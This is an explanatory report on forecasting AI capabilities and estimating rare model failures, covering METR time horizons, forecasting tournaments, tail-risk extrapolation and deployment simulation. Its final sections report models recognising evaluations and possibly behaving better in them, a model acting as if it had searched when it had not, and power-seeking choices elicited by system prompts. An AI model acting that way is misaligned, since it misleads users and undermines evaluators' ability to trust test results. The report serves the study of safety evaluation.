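METR has also run a controlled trial with experienced open-source developers. Models from early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, slowed these developers down. More recent models speed them up, according to the *Progress Report*, but METR no longer trusts its estimate of how much. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the one measured.

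For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these two ratings do not give a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

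### The gap inside OpenAI and Google

The largest reported gap between the benchmark and real work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI and Google have published data on their models' performance on internal work. Naam used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. At the November rate, it should have slightly more than doubled.

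OpenAI agrees with Naam about the direction of the gap. Newsroom America notes that the company reported weaker performance on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. The size of the gap is Naam's own calculation and depends on how index scores are converted to horizons.

Another of Naam's comparisons shows how inaccurate that conversion can be. It puts the frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which makes OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes. METR measured the best public models at 27 hours in November, but at 50% success. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, the best public models have an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours, or 14 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's figure of 33 is near the top of this range, but 133 is far above it.

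Naam lists three objections from critics, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure (the conversion problem) and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect comparisons with the frontier, but not the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible because, for instance, the request is contradictory or the necessary files don't exist. METR removes such tasks when it finds them, but a company's ordinary workload will contain some. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, that makes the 80% horizon about 3 times shorter. If 15% are impossible, it is 10 times shorter, and if 17.5% are, it is 32 times shorter, which would account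 for nearly the whole gap at OpenAI. The same 17.5% would only halve the 50% horizon, so comparing the two horizons at 50% would largely settle this objection.

Whose working time is measured could matter as much. METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the code, and its contractors could take 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If OpenAI's lengths are based on employees who know the code, 12 minutes of their time could equal one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how task length is measured, not from what the models can do.

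Slower growth inside the companies would be harder to dismiss, because a constant difference in units or a fixed share of impossible tasks should not change the growth rate much. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish that growth is slower, and employees may also give models harder work as the models improve.

The consequences for a safety case depend on the danger. An AI that speeds up research tenfold would need the judgement that AIs lacked on METR's November tasks, so the software trend probably predicts its arrival too early. Breaking into a computer network is closer to METR's software tasks, because the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. A developer therefore has little reason to expect the delay seen in ordinary office work for that kind of harm.

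## The record of public forecasts

Someone has to choose a trend line's starting point and growth rate, and decide when to stop trusting it. Forecasters make these choices openly when they publish a number and a date, and they can use evidence that a trend line leaves out, such as news of a new training method. Their judgement can enter a safety case directly, because the European Code of Practice lets a company express its estimated dates as a probability distribution.

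### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and if their 80% ranges contain the outcome about 80% of the time. A hit rate alone can't show this. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how likely the events seemed when the forecasts were made.

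For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For a range from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the equivalent is the interval score:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the outcome)

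The second term is zero when the outcome falls inside the range. A very wide range will usually contain the outcome but scores badly for its width, so a forecast scores well only if its range is narrow and still contains the outcome. For quantities that grow by multiples, such as time horizons, it makes sense to take logarithms before scoring.

Any such score needs many independent questions. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of capturing eight or more outcomes on ten independent questions.

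### Two early tournaments

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The record on MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had created, was then 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on robustness to deliberately altered images.

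Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but not the MATH miss. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit. The 2022 MATH result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The size of the MATH miss was also partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. If it had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high.

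*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt had published personal forecasts for June 2023, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of the one for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Steinhardt had also listed the expected sources of improvement. Most of them contributed, although the list left out the extra data that larger models train on. Checking the reasoning behind a forecast gives some assurance that its accuracy was not just luck, which the results on two questions could not give alone.

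The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
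|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four misses are underestimates. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would make the combination a 1 in 32,000 event, which would be overwhelming evidence of bad calibration. But all four share a cause, faster progress in language models. If the outcomes were as strongly dependent as possible, the combined probability would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43, which is still evidence against the forecasters but far weaker.

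The same participants overestimated progress in green technology, so general caution about technology does not explain their underestimates of AI progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI forecasts were too low partly because the superforecasters had missed recent results. In the tournament's opening stage, they put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, unaware that the record already stood at 50%.

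### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most were fairly junior, many worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. Participants could also give 80% ranges, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

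| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
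| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% of 111 |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the actual result, almost exactly the intended share. Because the ranges concern only five outcomes, they don't amount to 684 independent tests. If Cybench had ended near the median forecast, for example, nearly everyone's range for it would have contained the result. The figures pool many forecasters over five outcomes, so they don't show how often one forecaster's ranges hold over many outcomes, which a developer relying on that forecaster needs to know.

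The medians also depended on when respondents made their forecasts. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low by roughly 30%, and those made after it were too high by about 10%.

Four further questions in the survey come closer to safety assurance. In each, participants gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating for a dangerous capability: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous operation, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings but dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score that question. The average Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. On weapons, many forecasters had reasoned correctly that models would struggle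 to invent new threats. But OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and there the models advanced faster than expected.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, predicting $18 billion by the end of the year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, and giving all 15 equal weight raises the median pace to 84%.

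Even the accuracy of *AI 2027*'s time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the team's published graph, which contained a plotting error, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the team's model should have produced. The commenter who found the 2025 horizons far below the published graph was therefore right about it, but much of that miss came from the plotting error.

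At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also thought it quite possible that greater spending on reinforcement learning and larger training runs would cause a jump, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and forecast that the time horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

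That forecast soon proved too slow. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every 170 days gives 15 to 16 hours by late November 2026, but METR reported 27 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the reversal in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had performed well above expectations, and Opus 4.6 did so again even after Greenblatt had adjusted for the first two.

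### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, and aims to map the full spectrum of their views on AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

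On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast, and later results could still exceed the other two medians in the more than seven months that remained.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original rate. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The panel's longer-range answers implied even slower growth. The median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, but even the seven-month rate, starting from 1.5 hours, would reach it in September 2027. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but none had appeared in the data when they answered.

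On 17 January 2026, the AI Futures Project opened a successor to the 2025 survey, covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The forecasts are for all of 2026, so nobody can score them fully until the year ends.

In February, the group judged progress slower than *AI 2027* had described. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead of the scenario, though that comparison relies on METR's very uncertain estimate of the pace at Anthropic. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast in response to new evidence, but this change does not yet show whether the scenario was right.

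### Ajeya Cotra's two forecasts

Cotra's forecasts ranked third among those of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The longest published horizon at the time was just under five hours. Cotra set the forecast slightly above the earlier trend to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up.

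On 5 March Cotra called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, and it had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra expected that after ten more months of fast progress, models would surely solve more than half of all 24-hour tasks. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

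In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Taken at face value, this is close to the median of Cotra's January forecast, within its range, and about a quarter of the March guess that replaced it. So far, the January forecast has been more accurate than the March guess, even though Cotra withdrew it.

The March guess relied heavily on one measurement. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by the end of December requires doubling every three and a half months, which is close to the pace METR later reported. But the same growth from the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 gives only about 44 hours. Cotra had warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, but still revised the forecast substantially because of it.

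Cotra's January forecast was about the longest time horizon METR would report, so it can be scored as written at the end of the year, whatever tasks METR uses. Cotra had noted in advance that METR would need new tasks. How to score the upper end of the forecast is less clear, because Cotra expected that METR would not be able to measure a horizon that long accurately.

The March guess was about the true horizon on tasks like those in the suite METR used at the time. METR has since moved to a different set, in which tasks take people far longer and some are more open-ended, as Newsroom America notes. When METR last enlarged its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. A shift of that size in either direction would put the November result anywhere from 17 to 42 hours on the old scale. That uncertainty is enough to cast doubt on the upper end of the January range, but even 42 hours is short of 100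 hours.

If the human times for the new tasks have the weakness that ErnestScribbler examined, the error could be larger, and the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The table applies the interval score to Cotra's January range, measured in doublings. The range leaves out 40% of the probability, so α is 0.4 and each doubling by which the result falls outside the range adds a five-point penalty.

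| True horizon | Cotra, 15 to 40 hours | A vaguer forecast, 5 to 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 27 hours | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 62 hours | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Cotra scores clearly better than the vaguer forecaster at 27 hours, and the two score the same at 62 hours. The uncertainty in the measurement therefore affects the score about as much as anything Cotra did. The March guess had no range, so it cannot be given an interval score, but even 62 hours would fall well short of it.

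### Which way the misses run

Until about 2024, forecasters mostly underestimated language models, generalists more so than AI specialists. Since then, the record has been mixed. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. *AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt overestimated the pace of progress at the start of 2025 but was underestimating it by August. Cotra was about right in January 2026 but, as far as anyone can tell, overestimated the pace in March.

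Several of these forecasters seem to have revised their forecasts in response to the latest model. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks the dates that individuals give for artificial general intelligence, and finds that three *AI 2027* researchers moved theirs later during 2025, before two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, but a forecaster who overreacts to each release will swing back and forth. A company that tied its safeguards to such forecasts would have relaxed them in August 2025, a few months before the models improved sharply.

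For safety, the direction of error on dangerous capabilities matters more than the average direction, and the record on those capabilities is less reassuring. The largest benchmark miss in the 2025 survey was on cybersecurity, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The worst of the three threshold forecasts was about weapons. In both cases, forecasters had partly assumed that companies would avoid reporting alarming results, so they may have misjudged the companies as well as the models.

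### People against trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This result covers 38 questions, many of which suit simple rules because they concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on AI benchmarks.

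A more direct comparison is possible for 2025, because Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts for January 2026 cover three of the survey's benchmarks. Where they gave both a low and a high forecast, the table uses the high one.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Statistical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

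On the first two, the forecasts from 400 people and from a fitted curve had nearly the same error. On RE-Bench, people did far better than the curve. Those who forecast high scores there argued that reasoning models suited such tasks and that developers would train hard for them. A curve fitted mostly to older models could not reflect either factor. Judgement ought to help when forecasters know of a change in training methods that has barely reached the data. But this evidence comes from only one benchmark, and the expert panel's answers in 2026 suggest that judgement can just as easily lead people to discount a trend that is still holding.

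Public tournaments may also understate how accurately a developer could forecast its own models. One participant in Steinhardt's and the Institute's tournaments skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Developers have this kind of information about their own next models, so their forecasts should be better, but outsiders have no full record of those forecasts to check.

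### Benchmarks against real effects

Revenue was the survey's worst result, with a median forecast about half the true figure. Part of the error came from the question, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI in its starting value of $4.7 billion. The true rate at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure may therefore account for roughly half of the miss, and faster growth than almost anyone expected for the rest. The median forecast for public concern was three times too high.

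On this evidence, people forecast benchmarks better than effects, and their forecasts of effects have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Naam adds an example of overestimation, in which the *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons at 80% success that are 111 times as long as OpenAI's models manage on the company's own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. The doubts about units and impossible tasks in Naam's other comparisons also apply to these ratios. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. If so, forecasts of actual harm have the weakest basis, because serious harms are rare and leave hardly any trend.

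Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks also does not show whose judgment to trust about larger risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

### Gaps in the record

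The forecasts that people remember are a biased sample. People talk for years about a large miss such as MATH in 2022 but not about an unremarkable success, and forecasters choose whether to publish a review of their own work. Steinhardt's first impression, based on hallway conversations, was that AI experts had done even worse than the contest's forecasters, but when experts wrote down probabilities the next year, they beat the generalists. The surveys and tournaments avoid much of this problem because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported all the results.

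Public forecasts of AI capabilities inevitably cover few independent questions. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, so when models improve quickly in a given year, all the cautious forecasters do badly together. If each year counts as one independent observation, the public record since 2021 contains about five.

Some forecasts were also resolved ambiguously, which limits the record further. Within weeks of the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, but the forecast was resolved at 69.6%. Steinhardt's group had meant to rule out calculators, but the Metaculus question did not mention this restriction. The organisers resolved the 2025 RE-Bench forecast using the score of a model that had attempted five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks halfway through the year, and Epoch AI later revised the outcome from 66.3%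 to 72.6%. That revision was half as large as the median forecaster's final error.

A developer could prevent most of these disputes by freezing the tasks, tools and scoring rules on the day of the forecast and keeping a copy to run later. Capability thresholds would be harder to freeze, because a company that forecasts when it will cross a threshold can usually also rewrite it. OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its framework four months into the survey year.

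## Predicting rare failures of a finished model

Evaluators can test a finished model directly, but only on a tiny share of the queries it will receive. A typical safety test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while the most widely used models answer billions a day. Failures too rare to show up in development are therefore likely to appear in use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

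### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use. It then passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

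A test that finds no failures is less reassuring when the possible failure is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If failure rates of 1% and 0.5% seem equally likely beforehand, a run with no failures should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%. With 100,000 prompts, and a lower rate that is again half the higher one, a run with no failures reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than half once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

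These calculations assume that the tests are independent, which they often are not. If 1,000 prompts consist of 50 questions in 20 wordings each, and all wordings of a question pass or fail together, the evaluator has effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit is about 6%.

They also assume that the test cases resemble real use, and small differences between the two can greatly change the estimated risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The number of answers sampled also matters. When the team took only Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer to each of 313 requests, 1.6% of the requests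 produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% produced at least one.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure the developer has never seen. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. In data from about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. The 3/n rule would need only 30 tests without a failure to give the same limit, but new kinds of failure kept appearing in these sessions.

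### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A pass/fail test discards information, because a query that produced a safe answer may have come close to producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to make forecasts for many more queries than they test. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the bad behaviour. They then convert p to a score:

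ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

ln(1/n) ≈ a × ψ(n) + b

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger n. Each tenfold increase in queries then raises the top score by the same amount, so −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor. In the following invented example, the first two rows represent test results and the rest are extrapolated.

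| Number of queries | −ln p of the riskiest query | Chance that it produces the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the probability in the second row were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.6% instead of 2.1%.

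For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which doesn't require generating any answers.

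The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a large relative error could still be a small absolute one. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

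The forecasts were more accurate for more common failures. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled full answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

They also tested whether system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in two-option questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points in the cases where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

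### Later tests of the tail forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the line stays straight out to the number of queries in use, which is false for several common distributions, including the bell curve. The second is that the test includes the riskiest kinds of query that will occur in use. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to an especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has a 5% chance of including one, while 100,000 uses will include about five. If the test misses them, the line is fitted only to the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low. The paper also shows natural prompts whose highest scores in use lie above the fitted line.

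Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to stand for all harmful answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of (P_original / P_altered) × h

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how likely each model was to give that answer. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator could not use it on most commercial models.

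They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were accurate. This test is much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so rewordings of most of the original questions probably appeared in both groups.

For still rarer events, the result can depend on the estimation method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One established method, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate, and it scored best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. Overestimates are normally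 preferable in a safety case, but the developer would need to choose the method before seeing which one gives the more favorable estimate.

### Checking failure rates against real use

In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared predicted failure rates with the rates measured after release. To make the predictions, they took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer, and had the new model answer instead. An AI grader counted the failures in these answers and, after release, in the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates.

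When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the time whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

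But the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and its overall score was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed a lot but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed little, and a developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change a lot.

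The simulation's largest error was underestimating how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error for any kind of failure would have been about 2.5-fold.

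Matching the environment is harder for agents, because an unreleased model should not act on live systems. The team therefore simulated internal coding sessions by giving another AI model access to the original session and code and having it imitate the tools' responses. An AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but not that it accurately predicts a new model's failure rates.

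Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Evaluators can oversample riskier conversations and correct their estimates for this, but they have to know which conversations are riskier.

### Predicting success on a single task

Other methods predict whether a model will succeed on a particular task it has not yet tried. These predictions matter when a safety case relies on a model to do something correctly, because nobody can yet measure time horizons at 99% reliability.

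*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly by rating what the question demands. A language model scores each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. These cover abilities (such as logical reasoning), areas of knowledge, and how unusual or long the question is. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. For each AI model, a separate program learns from the model's past results how these ratings relate to success. If a question demands much more logical reasoning than the model has shown, the program should predict failure and the ratings should show why.

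The team tested this on 16,108 questions and 15 models. The table gives the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings, average | Language model trained on question text, average | Demand ratings, GPT-4o | Demand ratings, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
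| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Predictions based on the ratings hold up better on unfamiliar material than those based on the question text, but they still get worse, especially for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their data, which cover only some combinations of demands and include few questions too hard for the best models. Developers would most want predictions for those hard questions.

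Predicted and actual success rates differed by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks. This is accurate enough for choosing a model or deciding when to ask a person instead, but not for a task on which the model must fail no more than 1% of the time.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which had models estimate probabilities for individual cases, found that models' ratings of their own ability at a task were comparatively unreliable. Models that predicted one item in a dataset well also often did not predict another item in the same dataset well, so a developer has to validate each task separately.

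### Shifting use, adaptive users and recognised tests

All these predictions are much easier to check than forecasts about future models. OpenAI can compare 20 predicted rates with real ones soon after each release, whereas the public forecasting record contains only about five independent years. The 20 rates come from one model and one simulation, so they are not 20 independent checks, but the next release provides another set. OpenAI says it has already used the results in deployment decisions.

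Gradual changes in ordinary use seem manageable. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. A new tool or a new kind of customer could change use much more abruptly, and old conversations would contain no examples of the new use.

Failures are harder to predict when people try to cause them, because those people do not choose queries at random. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt. In the invented example above, the riskiest of 100,000 queries produces the bad output 2.1% of the time. An attacker who finds that query and repeats it 100 times has an 88% chance of getting the bad output at least once, and can share the query with others.

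The model may also behave differently in a test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model may recognise a test without acting on it. But if it recognised 99% of tests and always behaved well in those, only about ten of 1,000 clean results would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 26% instead of 0.3%.

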